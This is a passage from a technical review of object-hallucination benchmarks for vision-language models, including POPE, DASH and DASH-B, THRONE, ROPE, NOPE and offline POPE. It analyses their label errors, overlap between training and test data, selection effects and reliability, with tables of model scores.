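The simplest explanation is that the models began to say "no" more often. If the three sets share their positive questions, as in POPE, a fall in recall lowers accuracy by the same amount in each. Extra "no" answers also remove false positives, but the random set has few to remove and the adversarial set has many. A more cautious model would therefore score lower on the random set and higher on the adversarial set, even if it recognized objects no better than before. Yes rates would test this explanation, but the paper reports only accuracy.

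Testing one model on COCO alone could have led to the opposite conclusion. With both kinds of location training, the main Vicuna model gained one to two points on each of the three COCO sets. On the 285 other categories, it lost 0.9 points on the random set and 2.0 on the popular set but gained 1.7 on the adversarial set.

Location training also made little difference to the captions, and a model could still draw a box for an object that wasn't in the picture. One model described a woman in a painting that contained no woman, and drew a box for her. In another picture, it drew a box around a rhinoceros and called it an elephant.

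Each model trained for only two to four days on a single consumer graphics card, and Geigle and colleagues acknowledge that much more training might produce a benefit. Their results are good evidence that location training doesn't generally reduce hallucination, but weaker evidence about models trained on hundreds of times as much data.

### Had the models already seen the photographs?

Many VLMs learn from COCO's photographs, captions or labels, or from question sets built on them. Geigle and colleagues argue that tests based on COCO therefore probably underestimate how much these models hallucinate elsewhere. A model may have learned the general style of the collection, or it may have trained on the same photographs that appear in the test.

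The second is easier to overlook because COCO has two official divisions of its photographs. POPE uses the validation part of the 2014 division, according to the notes to Li and colleagues' code. That division had 82,783 photographs for training and 40,504 for validation. In 2017, COCO's organizers divided the same photographs again, into 118,287 for training and 5,000 for validation. At most 5,000 of the old validation photographs can be in the new validation part, so at least 35,504 of them, or 88%, became training photographs. At that rate, about 440 of POPE's 500 randomly selected photographs would now be training photographs.

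A model trained on all of COCO's 2017 training photographs has therefore been trained on most of POPE's test images. If its training data also includes the human captions, it contains the source of some of the object labels that determine POPE's correct answers.

It is harder to establish which VLMs this affects. Many papers test LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, and its published training instructions include downloading the 2017 training photographs. An overlap is therefore possible, but the training examples use only some of those photographs, which also include all of the 2014 training photographs. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the image numbers in the training file with those in POPE.

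The base models of Geigle and colleagues had probably never seen POPE's photographs. The researchers used 400,000 COCO captions, which fits the 2014 training part (roughly 414,000, at about five per photograph) better than the 2017 part (roughly 591,000). The models still scored almost nine points higher on COCO than on Objects365 with the same categories. If they hadn't seen POPE's photographs, memorized test images don't explain the gap, and removing the overlap from a model's training data wouldn't make its POPE score a fair guide to other photographs.

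### Other collections and newer models

*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that the mix of object classes in a test affects how models hallucinate. It also reports that models make more mistakes when they have to consider several objects at once.

A more recent comparison, *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses Pascal VOC, an older collection with 20 categories. Wen and colleagues built 9,000 existence questions from it, one positive and three negative per image. They trained a small detector to recognize from a VLM's internal signals when its answer was a hallucination, but didn't publish the VLMs' own accuracy on these questions.

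The table gives AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing would give 50%.

| VLM | Trained and tested on POPE | Trained on VOC, tested on POPE | Trained and tested on VOC | Trained on POPE, tested on VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.4% | 74.8% | 94.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5% | 74.4% | 92.1% | 87.6% |
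| InternVL2.5-4B | 81.1% | 75.5% | 92.8% | 82.6% |

A detector trained on one collection and tested on the other did 4.5 to 10.2 points worse than one trained on the collection used for testing. Wen and colleagues' detector does transfer better than a rival method, as they emphasize, but some of what it learned evidently applied only to one set of questions. The two sets also differ in their share of negative questions, so the new photographs may not account for the whole loss.

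All 20 Pascal VOC categories are also in COCO, so this comparison doesn't test unfamiliar objects. The detector's scores also don't show whether Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL2.5 answers less accurately outside COCO. The 13-point gap comes from four small models trained in 2024 almost entirely on COCO, so subtracting 13 points from a current model's POPE score would be a mistake. Models with broader training probably lose less, but measuring the loss would require running all three of Geigle and colleagues' tests on them, with checked labels.

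## DASH: searching web images for false answers

POPE and tests built from Objects365 start with labelled photographs. *DASH* (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations), by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, instead starts with an object and searches a huge collection of web images for ones that don't contain it but where a VLM still answers "yes". Nobody has to label the images beforehand, so the object can be almost anything with a name.

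DASH searches for groups of similar images that produce the same false answer, because a single false answer may be an isolated error. Suppose a model reports a kettle in a photograph that shows only a watering can. If it does the same for dozens of other watering cans, the mistake is systematic.

### Two ways to make a search query

The images come from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images with captions. Running a VLM on every image for every object would take far too long, so DASH uses queries to find images that are likely to cause mistakes. It creates these queries in two ways.

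The first, DASH-LLM, uses a language model to write text queries from the object's name. The queries describe scenes that don't contain the object but might make a VLM report it. For a kettle, a query might describe a camping stove on a picnic table. This resembles POPE's adversarial rule, except that the associations come from a language model's general knowledge instead of counts of COCO labels. The VLM under test doesn't influence the queries, so they lead only to mistakes that a language model can anticipate or that the search finds by chance.

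The second, DASH-OPT, uses a generated picture as the query. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that turns a description, in the form of vectors, into a picture. The program leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the vectors, C, to make the following loss for the picture q(C) as small as possible:

L(C) = −log p_VLM("yes" | q(C), object) − log(1 − p_det(object | q(C)))

The first term is small when the VLM gives a high probability to "yes". The second is small when an object detector gives a low probability that the object is in the picture. The loss is low only when a picture meets both conditions, as these invented values show.

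| Picture | VLM's probability of "yes" | Detector's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kettle | 0.99 | 0.90 | 2.31 |
| An empty beach | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.92 |
| A watering can that misleads the VLM | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The generator keeps the pictures fairly natural. Adjusting the pixels directly would be simpler, but it could produce noise that fools the VLM and resembles no real photograph. The program uses the generated pictures only to search for real images, so they never appear in the results.

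### From a query to a cluster

To find images that match a query, the program uses CLIP, a network that converts both text and images into vectors that can be compared. It retrieves the images whose vectors are closest to the query's and keeps those for which the VLM answers "yes" but the detector doesn't find the object. Each image it keeps becomes a new query, and the program retrieves and tests that image's neighbors in the same way. Many neighbors will pass if the VLM's mistake is systematic rather than a fluke.

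The program then sorts the images into clusters using DreamSim, a measure of how different two pictures look. It starts with small groups and repeatedly merges the closest ones. The distance between two groups is the average DreamSim distance over all pairs of images with one from each group. Merging stops when all remaining groups are more than 0.6 apart. Two groups can therefore merge even if a few of their images look quite different.

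DASH uses an object detector where POPE uses human labels, so the detector's mistakes affect the results. When the detector reports an object that isn't there, DASH discards a real hallucination. This is most likely with close lookalikes, so DASH probably misses some hallucinations in the images that most resemble the object.

When the detector misses a real object, a correct "yes" from the VLM counts as a hallucination. This error is more likely than in a random sample because the search looks for images on which the VLM and the detector disagree. For example, an image of a half-hidden kettle passes both tests if the VLM recognizes the kettle and the detector doesn't.

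### 950,000 images

The researchers ran DASH on PaliGemma-3B and two LLaVA-NeXT models, one built on the language model Vicuna and the other on Mistral. For 380 object categories, they found more than 19,000 clusters, or about 17 for each combination of model and object. The clusters contain about 950,000 images, an average of 50 each.

These numbers show that the mistakes are systematic. A VLM can answer almost all of POPE's negative questions correctly and still give the same false answer for hundreds of similar images. The numbers don't measure how often a user would encounter such an image, because the program examined only images near its queries, and nobody knows what share of ordinary images those make up.

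DASH also ran its search on groups of objects that appear with different frequencies in Open Images, another labelled collection. Systematic hallucinations were easiest to find for very rare objects, with about 500 images each, and harder to find for common ones. PaliGemma's training included similar yes-or-no questions about Open Images, so it had probably been trained much more on the common objects. That would explain its result, but the experiment didn't vary the training to test this.

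The apparent conflict with POPE's popular rule, which is based on the premise that models hallucinate common objects most, comes from a difference in what was measured. Li and colleagues counted the objects that models mentioned in captions without being asked, and models are unlikely to mention an obscure kitchen tool unprompted. DASH uses a question that names the tool and searches until it finds images that produce a "yes". POPE's rules can't reveal this weakness because COCO's 80 categories include few obscure objects.

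### Checking the supposed mistakes

An automatic search could simply collect the detector's errors. To see how often this happened, the researchers inspected images that DASH had found and compared them with PaliGemma's false positives on POPE.

| | POPE, 137 false positives | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| The object was in the image | 25.5% | 5.2% |
| Ambiguous | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| The object was absent | 51.8% | 87.0% |

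The detector's results gave a cleaner set of false positives than COCO's human labels did. This is surprising because the method looks for disagreements with the detector.

This doesn't show that the detector is more accurate than COCO's annotators. PaliGemma gave a clearly wrong "yes" to only 71 of POPE's 4,500 negative questions (1.6%). With so few real mistakes, the 1.7% of negative labels that RePOPE found to be wrong can account for a large part of the apparent mistakes. DASH searches for images that mislead the VLM, so it collects far more real mistakes for each error by the detector.

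If the 5.2% applies to the whole collection, about 49,000 of the 950,000 images do contain the object. That hardly changes the conclusion that systematic hallucinations are common, but anyone who used all the images as training examples with the answer "no" would mislabel those 49,000.

### DASH-B, a harder set of questions

The researchers used some of the images to build a fixed benchmark, DASH-B, which has 2,682 images covering 70 objects. Half of them (1,341) come from the DASH search and don't contain the object in question, and the other half do. The *DASH* project page gives the same total, although the paper also gives it as 2,642. Each image comes with one question asking whether the model can see the object, with an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no".

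The next table compares results on DASH-B with averages over POPE's three sets. The averages are calculated from the counts that Neuhaus and Hein published with RePOPE, using POPE's original labels.

| Model | True negative rate, POPE | True negative rate, DASH-B | Recall, POPE | Recall, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 85.6% | 57.3% | 93.5% | 97.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 95.7% | 50.3% | 83.1% | 97.8% |
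| PaliGemma2-10B | 97.2% | 48.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 97.3% | 40.9% | 79.7% | 96.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 86.8% | 37.0% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 89.6% | 30.1% | 89.0% | 93.4% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 96.9% | 26.4% | 77.3% | 97.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89.8% | 10.4% | 87.9% | 96.9% |

PaliGemma2-3B wrongly answered "yes" for 2.7% of the absent objects on POPE and 59.1% on DASH-B. Its error rate for absent objects on POPE is still only 2.9% with RePOPE's corrected labels, so label errors don't explain the difference. The three PaliGemma models were the most reliable of all the models on POPE's absent objects, but the oldest of them correctly answered "no" for barely a quarter of those in DASH-B.

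Although DASH-B's negative questions are very hard, every model in the table had higher recall on DASH-B than on POPE. This is partly because some of POPE's positive labels are wrong and partly because DASH-B's positive images are probably easier.

Because of this imbalance, a model that says "yes" too often can gain a lot of accuracy on DASH-B by saying "no" more often. Compared with InternVL2.5-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B missed about six more of every hundred objects that were present, but correctly rejected 13 more of every hundred that were absent. Its accuracy was higher, 75.1% against 71.7%, though its language model has only half a billion parameters. F1 on POPE does not favor "no" answers in this way.

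### Which models the images fooled

VLMs that weren't used in the search also give false answers on DASH-B. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the best of the 18 models on the project page, still said "yes" for 23.0% of the absent objects. InternVL2.5-78B did so for 49.7%, although its rate on POPE was only 4.3%. If different models made unrelated mistakes, images that fooled PaliGemma or LLaVA-NeXT would rarely have fooled InternVL, so the models clearly share many weaknesses.

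The language model seems to matter a good deal. The three LLaVA-NeXT models use the same kind of vision encoder with different language models, and the share of absent objects they accepted was 89.6% with Vicuna, 69.9% with Mistral and 63.0% with Llama. Some of that difference must come from the search, which targeted the Vicuna and Mistral versions but not the Llama one. The search less easily explains the 20-point gap between Vicuna and Mistral, since it targeted both.

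Larger models did not consistently have lower false positive rates. Among the InternVL2.5 models that share a large vision encoder, the rate rose from 42.7% at 26 billion parameters to 45.2% at 38 billion and 49.7% at 78 billion. The 8-billion-parameter version, which has a much smaller encoder, had a rate of 52.8%. A better encoder may have helped the larger models, but their language models also differ, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. In the Ovis2 family, the rate was 64.9% at one billion parameters, 72.7% at two billion, 69.0% at four billion and 55.2% at eight billion.

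With 1,341 negative questions, sampling error is up to about 2.7 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger because the questions cover only 70 objects, with about 19 negative images for each. Chance could explain the small differences between the three largest InternVL models, but not the gap between Vicuna and the others.

### Can images chosen for failure measure anything?

PaliGemma2-3B's true negative rate of 40.9% on DASH-B means that it gave a false answer about roughly 59% of the absent objects it was asked about. The images are in DASH-B because they cause false answers, so this rate can't be used to estimate how often the model gives false answers about absent objects in everyday use.

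Measuring a model's everyday error rate would require a random sample of the images people use and the questions they ask about them, with someone to check the answers. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a thousand such questions yield only about ten mistakes, and measuring the rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 9,500 questions. Searching for failures is a much more efficient way to collect mistakes for study, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

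Selecting images that a model gets wrong also makes comparisons between models less fair. Suppose two models each give a false "yes" for 1% of ordinary images, but never for the same ones. A test made from the first model's mistakes gives that model a true negative rate of 0% and the second model 100%, even though both err equally often on ordinary images. Real models share many mistakes, which reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it.

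The leaderboard is consistent with such an effect. The three models that DASH searched, PaliGemma-3B and the Vicuna and Mistral versions of LLaVA-NeXT, have three of the four lowest true negative rates. They are also among the older models, so they might have done badly anyway. A fairer test would search every model, include an equal number of images from each search, and report each model's score on the images found for the others. A new model would still have an advantage unless someone repeated the search for it.

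The objection is strongest against using DASH-B for a general ranking. For the 16 models whose names and sizes clearly match in both sources, the rank correlation between the true negative rates on POPE and DASH-B is −0.18. This is too close to zero to mean much with so few models, but it doesn't support the idea that rejecting POPE's absent objects predicts success on harder ones.

DASH-B is more useful for showing that a weakness exists, or for checking whether a change to a model has reduced it. The models that DASH didn't search still have a false positive rate near 50% on these images. This rules out the conclusion that they have almost stopped reporting absent objects, which their POPE scores might suggest.

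### Training on the mistakes

*DASH* reports that fine-tuning PaliGemma-3B on the images the search had found for it reduced object hallucination. These images are natural training examples because the model is known to get them wrong. However, the paper gives PaliGemma's original accuracy on DASH-B as 62.0% in one place and 56.4% in another, so the size of any improvement depends heavily on which baseline is right.

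The correct answer is "no" for every image the search is meant to find, so training on these images alone could also raise PaliGemma's accuracy on DASH-B just by teaching it to say "no" more often.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) clearly demonstrate this risk in *FINER*. They fine-tuned InternVL-3.5-8B to imitate correct answers to questions about things missing from an image, such as a car with a chrome bumper when the bumper was yellow. Training on only these negative questions lowered accuracy on RePOPE from 91.5% to 69.1%, whereas training on positive questions as well resulted in 92.2% accuracy.

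Their preferred method, FINER-Tuning, instead trains the model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of a correct answer relative to an incorrect one. They used up to 160,000 examples, balanced between positive and negative questions, and excluded COCO photographs. This version raised RePOPE accuracy to 93.1% and did not require a new search for each model's mistakes.

### Scores for newer models

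Xiao and colleagues also tested several models on DASH-B before and after this training. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | POPE, before | RePOPE, before | DASH-B, before | DASH-B, after FINER-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.2% | 92.3% | 58.0% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 92.4% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 88.6% | 91.5% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 89.5% | 91.8% | 55.8% | 61.3% |

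Before the training, the four models are within one percentage point of each other on RePOPE but spread over almost 19 points on DASH-B. InternVL-3.5-14B has the best POPE score and the worst DASH-B score, 12.5 points below that of the smaller model in its family.

InternVL-3.5-14B's accuracy of 55.8% is not far above guessing. The paper doesn't give its true negative rate, but most models on the DASH-B leaderboard find about 97% of the objects present. If InternVL-3.5-14B does too, it correctly rejects only about 15% of absent objects. The training would have raised that to about 26%, which is still very poor.

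Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues suggests that the low score is not due only to the choice of images in DASH-B. They asked the same model about one absent object at a time, using objects that a language model had suggested as plausible replacements for ones in the photograph, such as a pillar instead of a door frame. The model correctly answered "no" about 80% of the time for COCO photographs, but only about 58% for photographs from DOCCI, a collection that has long human-written descriptions and was not built by selecting images that a model had failed on.

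The DASH-B gains are modest for the two InternVL models, small for Qwen2.5-VL and absent for LLaVA-1.6. Another method, RLAIF-V, trains a model on preferences supplied by other models. It lowered OmniLMM-12B's accuracy on DASH-B from 79.0% to 76.3%, but cut the model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a test with free-form answers, from 34% to 29%.

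## Yes-or-no answers compared with free descriptions

When a VLM describes a picture, it selects which objects to mention without being asked about specific ones, such as a chair or a fork. A good POPE score is evidence of reliable descriptions only if models make similar errors when describing pictures and when answering yes-or-no questions.

### POPE's own check

Li and colleagues compared the POPE answers of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 with captions written by the same models. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, five of which appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" for 961 of the 1,034 objects that its captions mentioned.

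The figures for MiniGPT-4 appear inconsistent. It did not answer "yes" for 73 of the objects in its captions, yet only five of the objects for which it answered "no" appeared in those captions. The two counts may cover different questions, or some answers may have been neither "yes" nor "no".

The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because captions of eight words mention few objects and give a model little opportunity to contradict itself. If the captions covered POPE's 500 photographs, InstructBLIP named about 1.3 objects in each. Picking that many of COCO's 80 categories at random would have matched only about 22 of the 1,303 denied objects, while InstructBLIP's captions matched none.

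A model's answers can agree with its captions when both are wrong. If a caption mentions a fork that isn't in the image and the model then answers "yes" when asked about a fork, this check counts the two as consistent. The check also compares each model's answers only with its own captions, so it can't show whether a model with a better POPE score writes more accurate descriptions.

### Asking a model about its own description

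Longer descriptions contradict a model's own yes-or-no answers more often. In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, a VLM described a living room with a dining table and a potted plant on the floor, but neither was there. When asked about each object separately, the model correctly said "no" both times.

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, measured how often a model mentions an object in a description but answers "no" when asked whether it is there. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B write 500 detailed descriptions, used a language model to extract the objects, and asked LLaVA about each one. It answered "no" in about 10% of cases. Three object detectors usually agreed with the "no", which suggests that the short answer was more reliable than the description. Sun and colleagues warn that yes-or-no tests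 may therefore underestimate hallucination in free text.

In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model describe 500 COCO images, then asked it only about the objects it had hallucinated according to CHAIR. Removing the objects it then said were absent lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated from 14.3% to 9.3%.

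Those figures imply that LLaVA denied about 38% of its hallucinated mentions and confirmed the other 62%. Out of 1,000 object mentions, 143 would be hallucinated, and removing about 55 of those would lower the rate to 9.3% (88 out of 945). The researchers also used the labels to choose which objects to ask about, whereas a model checking its whole description would probably deny some real objects too.

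### THRONE: finding objects in free text

Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, compared hallucinations in free text, which they call "Type I", with hallucinations in answers to specific questions, which they call "Type II", across 11 VLMs. Their test has four steps.

1. The VLM receives each of 5,000 COCO images with the instruction "Describe this image in detail."
2. Three small language models read the description without seeing the image. For each of the 80 categories, they answer whether the text implies that such an object is present. Each model gets the question in three wordings, which makes nine answers.
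3. If all nine answers agree, the program records the object as mentioned or not mentioned. Otherwise it ignores that category for that image, which usually happens in 2% to 4% of cases.
4. The program compares the results with COCO's labels and calculates precision and recall for each category, then averages over the categories.

THRONE uses language models to avoid errors in CHAIR's word matching. For example, when one VLM wrote that a fruit display was inviting for shoppers, CHAIR counted a hallucinated person, although the sentence doesn't place any shoppers in the picture. From a manual check of 165 descriptions, Kaul and colleagues estimate that about 4% of THRONE's judgements are wrong, compared with about 9% of CHAIR's. Many of THRONE's remaining errors come from COCO's definitions, such as counting computer monitors as televisions.

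In another check, people examined 71 false positives from the descriptions. The VLM had hallucinated the object in 69 cases and confused it with a similar one in two. Confusion between similar objects, which caused many of the problems in POPE's labels, therefore explains very few of these false positives.

Kaul and colleagues combine precision P and recall R with a general form of the F1 score:

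F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and a smaller β gives more weight to precision. THRONE uses 0.5 because precision falls when a model describes objects that aren't in the image.

### Asking about all 80 categories

Kaul and colleagues also built POPE-C, a version of POPE that asks about every category in all 5,000 images, for a total of 400,000 questions per model. F1 scores fell for all 11 models. LLaVA-1.5 dropped from 86.1 to 69.7, and LLaVA-1.3 from 73.0 to 14.3. The researchers conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination in answers.

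That conclusion needs qualifying, because precision falls when a larger share of a test's questions are about absent objects. LLaVA-1.5's precision and recall on POPE imply that it answered "yes" to about 20% of such questions. COCO images average about 3.5 categories, so the model's POPE-C figures imply roughly two false "yes" answers among 76 absent categories, or about 3%. The average POPE-C question is therefore much easier than the average POPE question. POPE underestimates how many false answers a model would give if asked about every category, but not its error rate per question.

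LLaVA-1.5 rejected about 80% of POPE's absent objects, but in its self-check it rejected only 38% of the objects it had invented. Those objects are bound to be unusually hard for it.

### How closely are the two kinds of error related?

Across the 11 models, THRONE's rank correlation was only 0.2 with POPE and 0.4 with POPE-C. With so few models, a correlation of 0.2 is consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. The choice of images doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low correlations. When Kaul and colleagues ran THRONE on Objects365, the ranking had a 0.90 correlation with the COCO ranking after they excluded one outlier.

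The abstract of "THRONE" goes further and describes the two kinds of error as often anti-correlated. The evidence is three pairs of older and newer models in which the newer model did better on POPE but worse on THRONE. In two pairs, the THRONE score fell by less than one point, and only LLaVA shows a large reversal. The table includes versions of LLaVA that the researchers trained to list objects before describing the image.

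| Model | POPE precision | POPE recall | POPE F1 | THRONE precision | THRONE F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.3 | 58.0 | 98.4 | 73.0 | 79.9 | 76.5 |
| LLaVA-1.3 with object lists | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 86.2 | 81.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.9 | 90.8 | 86.1 | 69.9 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with object lists | 89.8 | 83.7 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 84.1 |

LLaVA-1.3 wrote more accurate descriptions than LLaVA-1.5 but had a much lower POPE score. LLaVA-1.3's recall of 98.4% and precision of 58.0% show that it strongly tends to answer "yes". This greatly lowers its POPE score but does little harm in a description, where no question mentions absent objects. Descriptions are open to a different kind of error because each new sentence depends on text the model has already written.

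The error can therefore appear in either the yes-or-no answer or the description. LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes behind a car without mentioning a traffic light, then answered "yes" when asked whether there was one. Another VLM answered that a fruit stall had no apples or oranges, then mentioned both in its description.

Kaul and colleagues added a training task in which LLaVA names objects that are present in or absent from an image and gives a rough location for those present. During testing, the model writes this list first. The lists improved both its descriptions and its yes-or-no answers. LLaVA-1.5's precision in descriptions rose by 16 points. Its false positive rate on POPE fell from about 20% to under 10%, but its F1 score there rose by only 0.6 because lower recall cancelled most of the gain.

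In more recent work on self-calibration, Chen and colleagues made both kinds of output worse by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on detailed descriptions by the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA's POPE score fell below the original 85.87, and it hallucinated more in descriptions for another benchmark, AMBER. The researchers attribute this to the weaker model learning to mention details it couldn't see. RLAIF-V training, by contrast, made OmniLMM-12B less accurate on DASH-B but reduced hallucinations in its free-form answers. A method that raises a POPE score still needs to be tested on descriptions, because a change to a model can affect the two kinds of error differently.

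In papers from 2025 and 2026, Sun's and Chen's groups used self-checks and still found that yes-or-no answers and free descriptions diverged. Both groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about the size of the gap in current models.

### Naming five objects at once

Descriptions are longer than POPE answers, cover many objects, and require the model to supply the names. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* isolates some of these differences with a test called ROPE (Recognition-based Object Probing Evaluation). Red boxes mark five objects in an image, and the VLM chooses a name for each from a list of 50. It names either all five in one answer or one at a time in response to separate questions.

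The table gives accuracy on images outside the training parts of the source collections.

| Model | Five of the same kind, together | Five of the same kind, separately | Five different kinds, together | Five different kinds, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68.1% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 63.1% | 71.9% | 8.4% | 23.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 79.4% | 77.9% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
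| MiniCPM-V | 59.9% | 47.8% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 79.8% | 54.5% | 53.7% |

All three LLaVA models did worse when they had to name five different objects together than when they named them one at a time. GPT-4o did about equally well either way, so naming several objects at once is not inherently harder.

Another test shows how earlier text can cause errors. The researchers chose images with four objects of one kind and a fifth of another, and gave LLaVA the correct names for the first four. Its accuracy on the fifth dropped almost to zero, because it nearly always repeated the earlier name. Accuracy was 23% when they asked about that object alone and 19% when it came first in the list. The image was the same in each case, so this is good evidence that LLaVA was following the pattern in the text.

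ROPE still differs considerably from a free description. Every box contains a real object, so the mistakes are wrong names for objects that are present. Models must also understand the numbered boxes and follow a strict answer format, and some scored zero, probably because they failed to do this.

### Questions whose answer is "none"

POPE's question "Is there a spoon?" leaves both answers open, whereas "Where is the spoon?" suggests that there is one. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) used questions of the second kind in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, with correct answers such as "none", "nobody" or "nowhere".

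They gave ChatGPT an image's caption and object labels and asked it to list objects that the caption didn't mention. A program put each object into a question template, and ChatGPT rephrased the result. This produced about 29,500 questions, and people judged 92% of a sample to be valid. When ChatGPT wrote whole questions in one step, only about half were valid.

All ten models scored below 10% on questions with negative answers, some of which came from older datasets. On the new questions alone, InstructBLIP scored highest, at 5.1%. It had correctly rejected 83.5% of absent objects on POPE's random set, though the two tests may have used different versions of the model.

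Hallucination alone can't explain such low scores. The main score required an exact match, so "There is no spoon in the picture" counted as wrong when the expected answer was "nowhere". Accepting any of the listed negative words raised the best overall score from 9.5% to 17.9%, but full sentences like that one still counted as wrong. The models also had little chance to learn answers like "nowhere", since only 0.4% of the questions in existing datasets had one. NOPE shows that models readily accept a false assumption in a question, but its scores exaggerate how often.

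### Offline POPE: answers taken from a description

Some researchers use offline POPE (OPOPE), which *HALC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced, to look for the answers to POPE's questions in a description instead of asking the VLM directly. The VLM describes the image, and a program maps the words to COCO categories as CHAIR does, then checks for the six objects that POPE would have asked about. An object counts as "yes" if the description mentions it and "no" otherwise.

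*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) uses a similar method but has GPT-4o mini check whether the description mentions each object.

Leaving an object out of a free description is weaker evidence than a "no" that the model failed to detect it. The model may have detected a cup but omitted it as unimportant, so recall measures thoroughness as well as perception. For this reason, *Nullu* (2024) replaces F1 with an Fβ score that gives recall less weight, and *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) specifies a β of 0.2.

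With that setting, recall has very little effect. In *Beyond Global Editing*, Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026) report the accuracy, precision and F score of unmodified models, which are enough to calculate recall and the F1 score.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (calculated) | F score, β = 0.2 | F1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.1% | 92.0% | 64% | 90.5 | 75 |
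| MiniGPT-4 | 71.2% | 93.7% | 45% | 90.0 | 61 |

MiniGPT-4 failed to mention more than half of the objects present, but its F score is only half a point lower than LLaVA's. With F1, the gap would be about 14 points.

Offline POPE also misses most possible hallucinations because it checks only three absent categories per image in each set. If a description mentions a toaster that isn't in the image, the error is counted only if "toaster" is one of those three. CHAIR checks the same text for all 80 categories, so it can detect more hallucinations.

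The name also causes confusion. Cheraghian and colleagues discuss their offline results under POPE and attribute them to its "binary yes/no probing format", although the models had not answered any yes-or-no questions. Offline scores and ordinary POPE scores measure different things, so comparing them is a mistake.

### Reliability and validity

In "Measuring the Measurers", Yan and colleagues applied four tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to hallucination benchmarks. They used 20 versions of nine open VLMs.

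- Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the models' scores in two runs of the same benchmark.
- Parallel-forms reliability is the correlation between scores on the original questions and on a reworded version.
- Content validity is the share of sampled questions with a correct and clear expected answer.
- Criterion validity is the correlation between automatic scores and people's judgements of the same responses.

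| Benchmark | Task | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Content validity | Criterion validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | Yes or no | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | Description | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Description | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | Free-form answer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
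| GAVIE | Free-form answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The yes-or-no tests gave almost identical results when repeated and agreed best with human judgements, but their scores changed most when the researchers reworded the questions. For these tests, the researchers negated each question, which reversed the correct answer, so a consistent model should have reversed its answers too. Qwen-VL-7B said "yes" to 32.5% of POPE's original questions, so it should have said "yes" to 67.5% of the negated ones, but it did so for only 2.1%. Otter said "yes" to about 76% of the originals and 80% of the negated versions.

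Yan and colleagues attribute this to habits of answering "yes" or "no". Those habits are real, but negation also makes the answers ambiguous. If the question is "Is there no chair in the image?", many people would say "no" to mean that there isn't one. The rewording was milder for the description benchmarks, where "Describe the image" became "Provide a description of the image". The figure of 0.36 is therefore poor evidence that POPE is less stable than a description benchmark under ordinary rewording.

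With that small change, the average description from one version of InstructBLIP shrank from 105 words to 10, and its share of hallucinated objects in AMBER fell from 15.1% to 3.7%.

POPE's high criterion validity, a correlation of 0.96, is based on people's judgments of the models' responses to POPE's own questions. It shows that the automatic scoring works well, but not that POPE scores predict hallucinations in free descriptions. THRONE found that relationship to be weak.

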